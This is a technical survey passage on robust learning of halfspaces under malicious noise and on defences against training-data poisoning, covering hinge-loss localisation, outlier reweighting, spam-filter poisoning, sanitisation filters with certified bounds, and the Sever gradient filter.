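Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, so learners usually minimise a substitute. A common choice is the hinge loss. For an input x with label y, which is +1 or −1, the hinge loss of a weight vector w is

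max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ),

where τ sets the scale. If w has length 1, a point on the correct side costs nothing once it is at least τ from the boundary. A point on the boundary costs 1, and the cost keeps rising in a straight line as the point moves further onto the wrong side. With τ = 0.1, a point 0.5 beyond the boundary costs 6. Every mistake costs at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate. The loss is also convex in w, which means that any local minimum is a global one and a computer can find it quickly.

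The drawback of a convex loss is that a single bad example can increase it by any amount. Long and Servedio proved in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (2011) that minimising a convex loss fails at noise rates of order εγ, where γ is the margin and all points have length at most 1.

Their proof needs only two features and two clean points. Take a target error of 5%, a margin of 0.01 and a noise rate of 0.8%. About 90% of the clean examples are at (0, 1) and 10% are at (0.01, 0), all with positive labels, so any halfspace with two positive weights is correct. The adversary places half of its examples, 0.4% of the data, at (1, 0) with a negative label. (The other half only ensure that the loss has a minimum.)

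When the first weight is zero, each example pulls on it in proportion to the example's first feature. The rare clean examples pull it up with a total force of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, while the bad ones pull it down with a force of 0.004. The loss therefore falls as the weight becomes negative, and because the loss is convex, its minimum is at a negative weight. The resulting classifier gets the rare clean point wrong, so its error is 10%, however large the sample is. The theorem covers differentiable convex losses, with or without the usual penalties on large weights. The argument also works for the hinge loss because it uses only the slope at zero.

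Long and Servedio slightly exceeded this limit with an algorithm that does not minimise a convex loss. It draws about log(1/γ) halfspaces at random, where γ is the margin, without looking at the data, and takes their majority vote. It repeats this many times, keeps the vote with the fewest errors on a test sample, and uses the result as the weak learner in a smooth boosting algorithm. This raises the tolerated rate by a factor of order √log(1/γ), which is about 2 when γ is 0.01.

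The bad points in the two-feature example would be obvious to a defender who knew how spread out the clean data was. The mean square of the first feature is 0.00001 for clean data, and the bad points raise it to about 0.004. A defender can infer the spread of the clean data from an assumption about its distribution, but not from a margin.

### One phase of the algorithm

Each phase starts from a classifier w of length 1 and uses three small numbers, b, r and τ, all roughly proportional to the current error.

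1. Draw new examples and keep only those in the band, where |w·x| is at most b.
2. Give each remaining point a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Among the vectors within distance r of w, find one that nearly minimises the weighted hinge loss with scale τ.
4. Rescale this vector to length 1, halve b, r and τ, and begin the next phase.

If each phase halves the error, seven phases reduce it from 100% to below 1%. The first phase needs a starting vector at an acute angle to the target, and Awasthi and colleagues show that a learner can always obtain one.

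The band gives the method its name, localisation, and makes each phase much easier than the whole problem. Two halfspaces whose boundaries meet at a small angle α can classify a point at distance b from one boundary differently only if the point also lies at least about b/α away in the direction of the tilt. The clean data have variance 1 in every direction and light tails, so such points are rare if b is several times α. Almost all the disagreement between the target and the nearby halfspaces is therefore inside the band.

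In each phase, the learner only needs a constant error rate inside the band, even when the final error it aims for is tiny. Suppose the current error is 8%, the band contains 20% of the clean data, and nearby halfspaces disagree with the target outside the band on at most 2% of all the clean data. An error rate of 10% inside the band adds another 2%, for a total of at most 4%. In the next phase, the band contains 10% of the data and the outside disagreement is at most 1%, so the same 10% error rate inside the band gives a total of at most 2%.

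The noise becomes more concentrated inside the band because an adversary can put all its examples there, where their share is of order η/b. If the last band contains 2% of the clean data, a noise rate of 0.1% becomes nearly 5% inside it. The last band contains a share of order ε of the clean data, so η/ε has to stay below a small constant. The tolerated noise rate is therefore proportional to ε.

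The hinge scale τ shrinks with the band so that a low loss still indicates a low error. The target incurs loss only on clean points within τ of its own boundary, and at most 1 on each. If τ is a small fraction of b, these points are a small share of the band, and the target's loss is close to zero. Any vector with a similarly low loss on the clean points must classify most of them correctly.

Corrupted points can still spoil the minimisation. A typical clean point has length about √d, so a corrupted point of the same length can have a projection of about r√d onto some of the vectors under consideration, and a hinge loss of order √d. The table shows how much each part of the method contributes for 10,000 features and a target error of 10%. The figures omit logarithmic factors in the third row and set every hidden constant to 1.

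| Method for isotropic log-concave data | Order of tolerated rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variance filter with smooth boosting | ε³/log²(d/ε) | 0.00075% |
| Hinge loss on all the data | ε²/√d | 0.01% |
| Hinge loss in shrinking bands | ε/√d | 0.1% |
| Hinge loss in shrinking bands, with weights | ε | 10% |

If the adversary can change only labels, the bands alone are enough to reach order ε, because the inputs are all clean and few of them project far onto the vectors under consideration. Under malicious noise, however, the adversary can place a mislabelled point close to the boundary but extremely far from the origin. Without the weights in step 2, the loss on that point could outweigh the loss on all the clean points combined.

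### Soft outlier removal

Klivans and colleagues' filter either keeps a point or deletes it. Awasthi and colleagues instead give each of the n points in the band a weight q(x) that reflects the algorithm's confidence that the point is clean. The weights must satisfy three conditions.

- Every weight is between 0 and 1.
- The weights add up to at least (1 − ξ)n, where ξ is an upper limit on the corrupted share of the band.
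- For every vector v of length at most 1 within distance r of w, the sum of q(x)(v·x)², divided by n, is at most c(b² + r²), where c is a constant.

The last condition limits the variance only in directions that the learner may still choose. The limit can be strict because clean points in the band vary little in those directions. Each such direction v is w plus a vector of length at most r. A clean point's projection onto w is at most b, and its projection onto the extra vector has a mean square of order r². With b = r = 0.01, the clean variance is of order 0.0002, compared with 1 in a typical direction.

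The ideal weights are 1 for every clean point and 0 for every corrupted one. They meet the condition on the total weight because at most ξn points are corrupted, and the variance condition because only clean points contribute to the variance. A solution therefore exists, although the learner cannot recognise the ideal weights.

For fixed v and x, (v·x)² is a constant, so each v gives a linear constraint on the weights. The learner therefore has to solve a linear program with infinitely many constraints. Methods such as the ellipsoid method can do this if a subroutine can check any proposed weights and return a constraint they violate. Here the subroutine looks for the allowed v with the largest weighted variance. This is like principal component analysis restricted to directions near w, and it takes polynomial time.

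Suppose a band contains 1,000 points, with b = r = 0.01 and a variance limit of 0.0004. The adversary has placed 50 of the points 20 units away along the boundary, so their projection onto one of the allowed vectors is 0.2. Each adds 0.04 times its weight q(x) to a sum that must not exceed 0.4, so their total weight falls from 50 to at most 10. If their labels are wrong for that vector and τ is 0.005, each has a loss of 41, and the down-weighting reduces their contribution to the average loss from about 2 to about 0.4.

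The solution may still give full weight to some corrupted points and reduce the weight of some clean ones, but neither does much harm. If corrupted points make up a fraction p of the total weight, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their contribution to the weighted average of |v·x| is at most √p times the square root of the weighted variance. This bound is of order √p·b, and dividing it by τ leaves a small constant when p is small. The total weight removed is at most ξn, so the same inequality limits the effect of losing clean points. The weighted loss therefore stays close enough to the loss on clean data for the phase to succeed.

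### Data requirements

The variance condition is feasible only if the clean sample has no unusually large variance in any allowed direction. The original analysis needed on the order of d³ examples to guarantee this for log-concave data. Shen proved in 2021 that the same algorithm needs only d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the minimum required even without noise.

The improvement comes from splitting v into w and a remainder of length at most r. The band already limits every point's projection onto w, so it remains only to bound the largest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the clean points in the band. By a matrix Chernoff bound, about d points are enough for this. A band of width b contains a share of order b of the data, so collecting d points takes about d/b draws. Since b never falls far below ε, this is at most roughly d/ε.

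The learner needs labels only for points in the band. The number of labels is roughly proportional to d and grows only with a power of log(1/ε), which helps when inputs are much easier to get than labels.

Shen also extended the guarantee to nasty noise. In the proof, the clean points that remain in the band and those that the adversary removed together form a random sample, and losing a small share of it changes the loss very little. The learner has to request a new batch of data in each phase, about log(1/ε) in all, and the adversary corrupts each batch separately. This differs from the situation of a defender who has one fixed data set.

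Localisation also requires the band's share of the data to shrink as the band narrows, which may not happen with yes-or-no features. For such data, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended their algorithm from label noise to nasty noise without using bands. They added an outlier-removal step that limits how far the remaining inputs can spread in any direction.

### A constant noise rate

A tolerated noise rate proportional to the target error ε becomes very small when ε is small. Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, gave the first efficient algorithm whose tolerated noise rate does not depend on ε, d or the margin. The algorithm requires strong assumptions about the clean data.

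The clean inputs must come from an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave distributions, each with a standard deviation of at most 1/√d in every direction. They must also lie at least a margin γ from the target's boundary, where γ is at least 16 ln(2/ε)/√d. The centres of the components must be within 2γ of the origin. For a target error of 1%, the margin must be at least 85 standard deviations.

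The algorithm first deletes every point whose norm is larger than a clean point's could plausibly be. It then finds weights once, applying the variance condition in all directions, and minimises the weighted hinge loss. It does not use phases or bands.

The proof compares the pulls of clean and corrupted examples on the classifier. Suppose the final classifier gets a clean point wrong, and take the thin slab of points at almost the same distance from its boundary as that point. Kunal Talwar called such a slab a pancake in earlier work on the hinge loss. If the slab contains a share ρ of the clean data, those examples together pull the classifier towards the target with strength of order ργ per training example. Without weights, corrupted points all in one direction could pull with strength of order η, so Talwar's method tolerated noise only of order γ. The variance condition reduces the corrupted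 pull to order γ√η. Both pulls are now proportional to the margin γ, so the clean one is larger whenever √η is below a constant multiple of ρ. In that case the classifier could not have been at the minimum, so it must get the point right.

Shen proves the result for noise rates up to 1/2³², or about one example in 4.3 billion, although the last inequality in the proof allows 1/2²⁸, about one in 270 million. For 1,000 features, a target error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires about 10 trillion examples, of which about 2,300 may be corrupted. This noise rate is too small for any practical use, but the result is important because the rate is constant.

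### Why this does not contradict the ceiling

Any constant rate of malicious examples exceeds the ceiling of ε/(1 + ε) once the target error ε is small enough. But the ceiling applies to learners that must work for every distribution, and the distribution used in its proof depends on ε. In the spam example, the disputed messages had probability ε, so a smaller ε made them rarer and easier for the adversary to imitate.

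The assumptions behind the constant rate rule out such rare disputed inputs. A log-concave distribution has no gaps, so with a margin each component of the mixture lies entirely on one side of the boundary. Two possible targets can then disagree only about whole components, each of which makes up at least 1/64 of the clean data. To make one component appear equally often with either label, the adversary needs η = (1 − η)/64, which is 1/65, or about 1.5%, regardless of ε. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) proves more generally that, under a strict margin, noise at rate η can make two targets indistinguishable only if the mixture has at least (1 − η)/η components.

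Shen asks whether an efficient algorithm could tolerate noise rates arbitrarily close to one half. The same calculation shows that, under these assumptions, this is impossible when ε is small and the mixture has two or more components. With two equal components, an adversary that controls a third of the data can hide the correct label of one of them.

The choice of target error is also more restricted than the theorem suggests, because the required margin grows with log(1/ε). Reducing the target error from 1% to 0.01% raises the required margin from 85 to 158 standard deviations. Li points out that the margin is a fixed property of the data, so a learner cannot increase it by asking for a smaller error. Shen believes that using the algorithm inside Awasthi and colleagues' phases, each of which needs only constant error, could remove the logarithm.

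### What variance cannot detect

Li traces both the tiny constant and the growing margin to the use of variance, which reveals only a little about a distribution.

For example, suppose the clean data has scale σ and 2% of the clean points lie in two small clusters, 10σ from the centre in opposite directions. An adversary with a noise rate of η = 1% adds points to the same clusters. These points add 0.01 × 100σ² = σ² to the variance, which a limit of a few σ² allows. But their combined pull can reach 0.01 × 10σ = 0.1σ, ten times that of points at a typical distance of σ. Weights that ignore labels cannot separate the adversary's points from the clean points in the same clusters. In general, the pull can be of order √η instead of η, so the tolerated rate is the square of an already small number.

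Limiting higher moments reduces the loss. If the average of (v·x)⁴ is also small for clean data, limiting it reduces the pull to order η^(3/4), and higher powers bring the exponent closer to 1. Fourth powers would raise the 1/2²⁸ in Shen's proof to about one in 400,000 if all other constants stayed the same, but the constants get worse as the power rises, and the running time grows quickly. Even with very high powers, the rate Li can prove stays below ρ/4, which is about 0.1% if each slab contains 1/256 of the clean data.

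The margin grows because the proof must also show that almost every slab contains enough clean data, and a few moments are not enough to show this. For example, a distribution that takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has the same first five moments as the standard bell curve. Yet the bell curve puts 24% of its probability between 0.5 and 1.5, where the three-point distribution has none. Slabs further from the centre require more moments, and a smaller target error requires the proof to cover slabs further out. A learner that relies on such proofs must therefore use moments of order log(1/ε) or have a margin that grows with 1/ε. Li's limits apply only to methods that use only the moments of the clean distribution, so another kind of efficient algorithm might avoid them.

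### Sparse halfspaces

When the target uses only s of the d features, a learner can learn from far fewer examples. Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, adapted the shrinking bands to this case. Their algorithm tolerates noise of order ε with about s²log⁵d/ε examples. It first deletes points with an implausibly large value for any feature, and restricts the search to nearly sparse vectors.

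*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) does the same for the constant-rate algorithm, under nearly the same assumptions on margin and distribution. When s of the d features are relevant, its algorithm needs on the order of s²log⁵d examples, apart from factors that depend on ε and the failure probability. The general algorithm needs on the order of d·log⁴d. With a million features, ten of them relevant, and a hidden constant of 1, these come to about 50 million and 36 billion examples respectively.

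The variance condition now has to hold only for nearly sparse vectors v, but finding the one with the largest variance is NP-hard. Zeng and Shen replace the products of v's entries with a matrix H that satisfies a few convex conditions. Every allowed v corresponds to such a matrix, so a limit that holds for all the matrices also holds for all the vectors. The set of matrices is easy to search by semidefinite programming, a generalisation of linear programming to matrices. Because this set is larger, the condition is stricter, but the ideal weights still satisfy it when the sample is large enough.

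The paper proves the guarantee for noise rates up to 1/2²⁸ and states that more careful constants would give a limit of 1/(2⁹k²) for a mixture of k components. This second limit is about one example in two million for 64 components and about one in 2,000 for two.

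## Outlier removal before training in spam filters and text classifiers

The filters for halfspaces depend on knowing how much clean data should vary. Nobody knows this for email or film reviews, so security engineers use outlier tests that don't require it. In this approach, called data sanitisation, they test every training example, delete those that fail, and train an ordinary model on the rest. Without a known distribution for clean data, there is no general theorem about how much poison is safe, so researchers have to measure the damage, or calculate a limit on it, for each data set.

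### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns a spam score for each word from the messages that contain it. It combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message and labels the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. The attacker can add messages to the training set, but only with the label spam. In a "dictionary attack", these messages contain a very large number of ordinary words. Those words then acquire high spam scores, which makes legitimate messages containing them score higher too. When attack messages containing 90,000 common words made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

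The defence, called Reject On Negative Impact, judges a message by what it does to the filter.

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from an initial pool.
2. Train the filter on the 20 messages, then again on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Do this for five random draws, and reject the candidate if the average harm is too large.

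Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. On average, every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, out of about 25 in the validation set. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two numbers caught every attack message without a false alarm.

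The method fails against a "focused attack", which aims to block one particular future message. A contractor might send spam containing the names of a competitor's products and employees, so that the filter sends the competitor's bid to the spam folder. Few validation messages contain those words, so training on the attack messages hardly changes accuracy on the validation set. Nelson and colleagues found that the test could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. In later trials, it removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target message's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of the words.

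Even an attack on overall accuracy could pass the test if each message did little enough damage. A message that made the filter misclassify four out of 25 legitimate messages would look no worse than ordinary spam, and an attacker can send hundreds of them. The test uses tiny training sets partly because a single message has a visible effect among 21 but usually not among 10,000. It also assumes that the initial pool is clean, and the repeated training made an unoptimised version about a hundred times slower than normal. Researchers have since tried the method on regression.

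### The sphere and slab rules

A filter based on geometry needs no retraining. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied two such filters that use only the mean input of each class. The mean is μ_y for the class with label y and μ_−y for the other class.

- The sphere rule keeps a point x with label y if its distance from its own class mean, ‖x − μ_y‖, is at most a threshold r_y.
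- The slab rule keeps the point if |(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)| is at most a threshold s_y. This quantity is the point's distance from its class mean along the line through the two means, multiplied by the distance between the means.

The defender can set the thresholds by choosing what share of the data to remove, such as 30%.

The slab rule can remove malicious points that the sphere rule keeps. Suppose there are 100 features, each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the class means are 4 units apart. A typical clean point is then about 10 units from its class mean, because the small deviations in all 100 features add up, so the sphere needs a radius of a little over 10 to keep most clean points. A sphere that size would also keep a point labelled positive that lies 6 units beyond the negative mean, where it would do great damage. A slab rule that allows 2 units either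 side of the class mean, measured along the line through the two means, keeps about 95% of clean points and prevents the attacker from placing that point past the midpoint between the means.

### Bounding the worst attack

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on the harm any attack can do by adding a given number of points. Their attacker knows the clean data, the filter and the learning algorithm, but can only add points, so it is weaker than the nasty adversary. The poison ratio α is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points, so a ratio of 30% means that poison makes up 23% of the training set.

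Any single model gives an upper limit on the trained model's loss on clean data. Suppose some linear classifier has an average hinge loss of 0.04 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any point that passes the filter. With α at 30%, the poison adds at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per clean example, for a total of 0.10. The defender's trained model has the lowest total loss on the same data, so its total is also at most 0.10. Loss is never negative, so its loss on the clean points alone is also at most 0.10. Each misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the trained model gets at most 10% of the clean points wrong.

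The tightest limit of this kind comes from the model θ that minimises

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on clean data) + α × (largest loss of θ at any permitted point).

This is a minimax problem, in which the defender chooses the model to minimise a loss and the attacker chooses the points to maximise it. Steinhardt and colleagues solve it with online learning, a family of algorithms that update a model after each new example. In each round, their algorithm finds the permitted point with the largest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce U. For a linear classifier and these two rules, finding the worst point is a routine optimisation problem. The hinge loss is convex, so U is also convex and the adjustments move the model towards the minimum of U.

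The points the algorithm finds along the way also form an actual attack, and the loss from that attack is a lower limit on the worst case. The gap between the two limits is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its models did per round than the best fixed model. Average regret shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so the two limits are nearly equal on a large data set.

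Applying the calculation to error on future data requires two assumptions. The first is that loss on the clean training set is close to loss on fresh clean data, which requires a large enough data set or a sufficiently regularised model. The second is that removing unusual clean points hardly changes the model, which is needed because the filter removes some of these points but the calculation keeps them all. Tighter thresholds restrict the attacker more, but they also remove more clean points, which makes the second assumption less likely to hold.

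### Which data sets resist

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class means, which no real defender has. They trained support vector machines (linear classifiers that minimise the hinge loss) on four data sets, three of which are shown in the table.

| Data set | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Poison ratio | Highest error found | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
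| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | 784 | 1% | 30% | 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | 30% | 4% | 10% |
| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 3% | 23% | none of use |

The fourth dataset, a set of Enron emails with about 5,000 word features, was also much easier to attack than the images. On both text sets, the upper limit was far above the best attack found, partly because a poisoned review has to contain each word a whole number of times. The true worst case for IMDB could therefore be higher than 23%.

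### Why dimension matters

The slab rule restricts the attacker in one direction, but the sphere rule still lets the attacker vary the poisoned points in all the others. This freedom grows with the number of features, even when the extra features are unrelated to the class.

In the example with 100 features, suppose the learner is the averaging algorithm, the origin is halfway between the means and clean data are plentiful. The clean points, multiplied by their labels, average 2 units along the line between the means. With α at 3%, an attacker can place its points 10 units away at right angles to that line, which shifts the average by 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 in that direction. The error rises from 2.3% to only 2.4%. If the data also have 9,900 irrelevant features with the same standard deviation, a typical clean point is 100 units from its class mean, so the sphere has to grow to about that radius.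 The classes are as far apart as before, but the sideways shift becomes 3 and the error rises to about 13%.

The counts of most of the 89,527 words in the IMDB reviews are little help in telling whether a review is positive. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the attack's success to these irrelevant features and to the weak separation between the classes.

The number of features alone does not determine how vulnerable a data set is to poisoning, since Dogfish has more features than MNIST-1-7 and also resists it. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, worked out the optimal attack on classes with Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions. They proved that a linear learner resists poisoning if the classes are far apart and vary little, and the attacker can only place points in a small region. This largely explains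 why the best attacks do severe damage on some benchmark data sets and very little on others, even when the defender uses no filter.

### Means computed from poisoned data

A real defender has to estimate the class means from data that already contain the poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues tested this case with a poison ratio of 30%, their attack raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. When the defender knew the true means, the certified limits were 7% and 10%.

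The poisoned points shift a class mean, which changes the direction of the line between the two means. The slab rule then measures distance along the wrong direction and accepts points far outside the region it would have accepted on clean data. This is the same masking that hid the mistyped measurement from an ordinary z-score.

The attacker needs a lot of poison to do this. If all the poison goes into one of two equally large classes, a 30% ratio of poison to clean data makes 37.5% of that class poisoned, but a 3% ratio makes only 5.7% of it poisoned. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image sets resist attack at ratios up to 5%. The calculation is less dependable here, however, because the permitted region changes with the poison and the upper and lower limits may no longer meet.

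### Poison that looks ordinary

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that an attack can succeed with poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data, without moving the class means much. They tested five filters, each fitted to the poisoned data and set to remove 5% of every class. Two were the sphere and slab rules. The other three removed, respectively, points far from their nearest neighbours, points far outside the main directions in which the data vary, and points with a high loss under a model trained on all the data, including the poisoned points.

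Older attacks, which took no account of the filters, all failed. The new ones got past all five filters on the two text sets.

| Data set | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | hardly changed |

On all ten MNIST digits, where Koh and colleagues tested only two of the filters, the error rose from 7.5% to at least 13.7%.

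The poisoned points were grouped closely together, and the filters gave each one an ordinary score. All five filters score points one at a time, which suits independent accidents such as typing errors, but grouped points have one another as near neighbours. Fitting a group also lowers a model's total loss more than fitting a single stray point, so the poisoned points' loss may be low by the time the defender measures it. Trimmed loss may have the same weakness, since the fifth filter is a simple version of it.

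Attackers needed control over the inputs to raise the error substantially. When Koh and colleagues let an attacker change only labels, the error on Enron rose by just 2 percentage points, even with the sphere rule as the only defence.

The main tests assumed an attacker who knew the test set and exactly how the defender trained the model. Without the test set, the strongest attack on Enron still produced an error of 19%. When the defender used a different loss function or a less exact training procedure than the attacker expected, only the filter based on loss, out of the five tested, prevented much of the damage. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, generally made matters worse under the sphere rule because the more constrained model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data.

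Much of the damage comes from the convex loss. Koh and colleagues point out that a learner that directly minimised its number of mistakes would lose little accuracy. With a poison ratio of 3%, its error on the clean training data could rise by at most 3 percentage points, to roughly 6% on Enron instead of 24%. Such a learner performs Kearns and Li's empirical risk minimisation, and computing time is still the obstacle.

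### What the certificate covers

These attacks are consistent with the 2017 certificate, which gave useful guarantees for MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, where the defences held up fairly well in 2018, but not for Enron or IMDB. The worst attack depends on the data as much as on the filter, so a sphere rule that is safe for handwritten digits may be useless for email.

Steinhardt and colleagues intended the certificate for the design stage, when a developer can compare filters on known data sets before choosing one. Calculating it requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have. It does not extend to neural networks, because their loss is not convex and an attacker might steer training towards a bad solution that the calculation ignores. It also limits only average loss, so it does not rule out an attack on chosen inputs.

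### Geometric filters since 2025

The sphere rule flags a point that is too far from the mean of its own class. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) instead flags a point that is too close to the mean of the other class, and reports that this simple threshold works well. But the rule is a response to one known attack, and the filters that Koh and colleagues tested had also stopped every existing attack until someone designed one to evade them.

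Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, tried geometric filtering in federated learning, where clients train on their own data and send model updates to a central server. The server discarded updates that lay far from the rest, a defence they trace to Steinhardt and colleagues. One of the ten clients was malicious, but it aimed to get more credit for its contribution rather than to make the model less accurate, and it made its updates resemble honest ones. Precision (the share of discarded updates that came from the malicious client) and recall (the share of the malicious client's updates that the server discarded) were both between 0 and 0.02, compared with 0.10 for picking a client at random.

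Accuracy fell by at most 4.4 percentage points in these experiments, and in some it rose. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether geometric filters protect accuracy, which is the subject of the certificate, but it shows that the filters cannot reliably identify an attacker with another aim.

*SAGE* (2026) argues that filters without verified examples tend to discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison. It cites an earlier comparison of five selection criteria on the CIFAR-10 photographs, in which none picked out clean data precisely enough and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. Its own approach starts from a small number of verified examples. Investigations of past incidents turn up both clean and poisoned examples, and *SAGE* observes that existing defences use only one kind.

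Verified data help only if the attacker has not tampered with them, and Koh and colleagues note that poisoned examples with plausible labels can deceive human checkers. A defender with plenty of trusted data could train on that alone, but one with only a little may reject good examples that differ from it. Koh and colleagues left open whether a small trusted set can stop a determined attacker without the defender also rejecting good examples. They found methods with proofs under stated assumptions more promising, including one that looks for outliers in the gradients of the loss instead of the inputs.

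## Sever and outlier removal by gradients

A training example affects a model only through the gradient of its loss, a list of numbers for how the loss changes with each parameter. Training moves the parameters against the average gradient until that average is close to zero. A group of ordinary-looking examples can therefore move the model a long way if their gradients all point in the same direction. An example with a strange input has no influence on where training stops if its gradient is zero. For this reason, *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies a variance filter, like the one for halfspaces, to gradients instead of inputs.

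### The algorithm

1. Train an ordinary model on the current examples until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient from each.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred gradient in each row.
4. Score each example by the squared projection of its centred gradient onto v.
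5. If the average score is below a level based on how much clean gradients should vary, output the model. Otherwise, draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, delete every example above it, and return to step 1.

Step 1 can use any learner that ends near a point where the average gradient is zero, so a defender can keep using existing software. In linear regression, an example's gradient is its residual multiplied by its input. A high score therefore requires both a large error and an input that lies far out in the direction v.

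Suppose the model is an estimate of the mean of ten points in the plane, two of which are corrupted. The loss on each point is half its squared distance from the estimate, so the gradient is the estimate minus the point.

| Examples | Gradient | Length | Score | Gradient after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 corrupted | (4, 0) | 4 | 16 | deleted |
| 1 clean | (−1, 4) | 4.12 | 1 | (0, 4) |
| 4 clean | (−1, −1) | 1.41 | 1 | (0, −1) |
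| 3 clean | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |

The gradients add up to zero, so training has finished. The squares of their horizontal components add up to 40 and those of their vertical components add up to 20, so v is horizontal. A filter based on gradient length would remove a clean example first. Sever gives each of the two corrupted examples a score of 16 and each clean one a score of 1. A random threshold between 0 and 16 removes both corrupted examples and, 15 times out of 16, no clean ones.

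The average score in this round was 4. After retraining, the direction of greatest variance is vertical and the average score is 2.5. With a stopping level of 3, Sever stops here and keeps the unusual clean example.

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that deletes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples for a fixed number of rounds. It needs no estimate of the clean variance, but it runs every round even if the outliers are already gone. In this example, a second round would delete the clean point with gradient (0, 4).

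### The guarantee

The theorem covers essentially nasty noise at rate η. It assumes that at every parameter setting the learner might reach, the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, and their average is within σ√η of the gradient of the expected clean loss. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then ends at a point where that gradient has length of order σ√η, plus any error left by the learner.

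The first part of the proof shows that each round deletes, on average, at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones. The threshold is drawn uniformly at random, so an example's chance of deletion is proportional to its score. Clean gradients vary little around their own mean, so they can have high scores only if that mean is far from the overall mean. In that case the corrupted gradients, being fewer, must lie much further out on the other side to balance them, so their squared distances add up to more. In the example above, the eight clean scores total 8 and the two corrupted ones total 32.

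The number of remaining corrupted examples plus the number of deleted clean ones therefore tends not to rise. This sum starts at no more than ηn for n examples, and with probability 9/10 it never exceeds 10ηn, so Sever deletes at most 11ηn examples in total. The argument also requires at least two-thirds of the examples to remain, so as written it covers noise rates up to about 3%.

Once the filter stops, no direction has a variance much above σ². As with the filter for halfspaces, this limits how far the remaining outliers can shift the average. Here the shift is at most of order σ√η.

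This bound does not depend on the number of parameters d, because the filter tests the variance in one direction at a time. A filter based on gradient length has the same weakness as the sphere rule. The length of a typical clean gradient can be σ√d, and an adversary could give all its gradients that length and point them the same way, shifting the average by ησ√d. With 10,000 parameters and η = 1%, the shift is σ, compared with order 0.1σ under Sever.

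The amount of data required grows with d. For linear regression, the theorem requires on the order of d⁵/η² examples, which is about 3 × 10^17 for 500 features and η = 1% if the hidden constant is 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues used 5,000 examples in their 500-feature experiment.

The guarantee that a small gradient gives depends on the loss function. If the loss is convex, the final clean loss is within order rσ√η of the minimum, where r is the radius of the region of allowed parameters. If the loss also has curvature of at least ξ, the excess falls to order ησ²/ξ. For support vector machines (SVMs), the bound on the excess hinge loss is of order η^(1/4). With a hidden constant of 1, this bound is 0.32 at η = 1%, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

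The theorem also holds for non-convex models such as neural networks, but its guarantee is much weaker there. A gradient near zero means only that small changes to the parameters would hardly reduce the clean loss. The model could still be at a poor local minimum, possibly because of the corrupted examples. The variance assumption is also hard to check for a network, since it must hold at every parameter setting in the region.

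*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018) independently proposed filtering during training by replacing the average gradient in each step with a robust estimate. Diakonikolas and colleagues analysed a similar method and found that it needs weaker assumptions, because a different set of clean examples may be well behaved at each step. But each step must process the whole data set, whereas Sever usually needs only a few rounds of retraining.

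### Regression experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues compared Sever with no defence, RANSAC, and four filters that respectively delete examples with an unusual input, a high loss, a large gradient and a large centred gradient. They gave RANSAC an advantage by using the test error to choose its best model.

The regression tests used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, on two data sets. One was synthetic. The other came from drug discovery and had 3,084 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and the task was to predict protein activity from 410 features.

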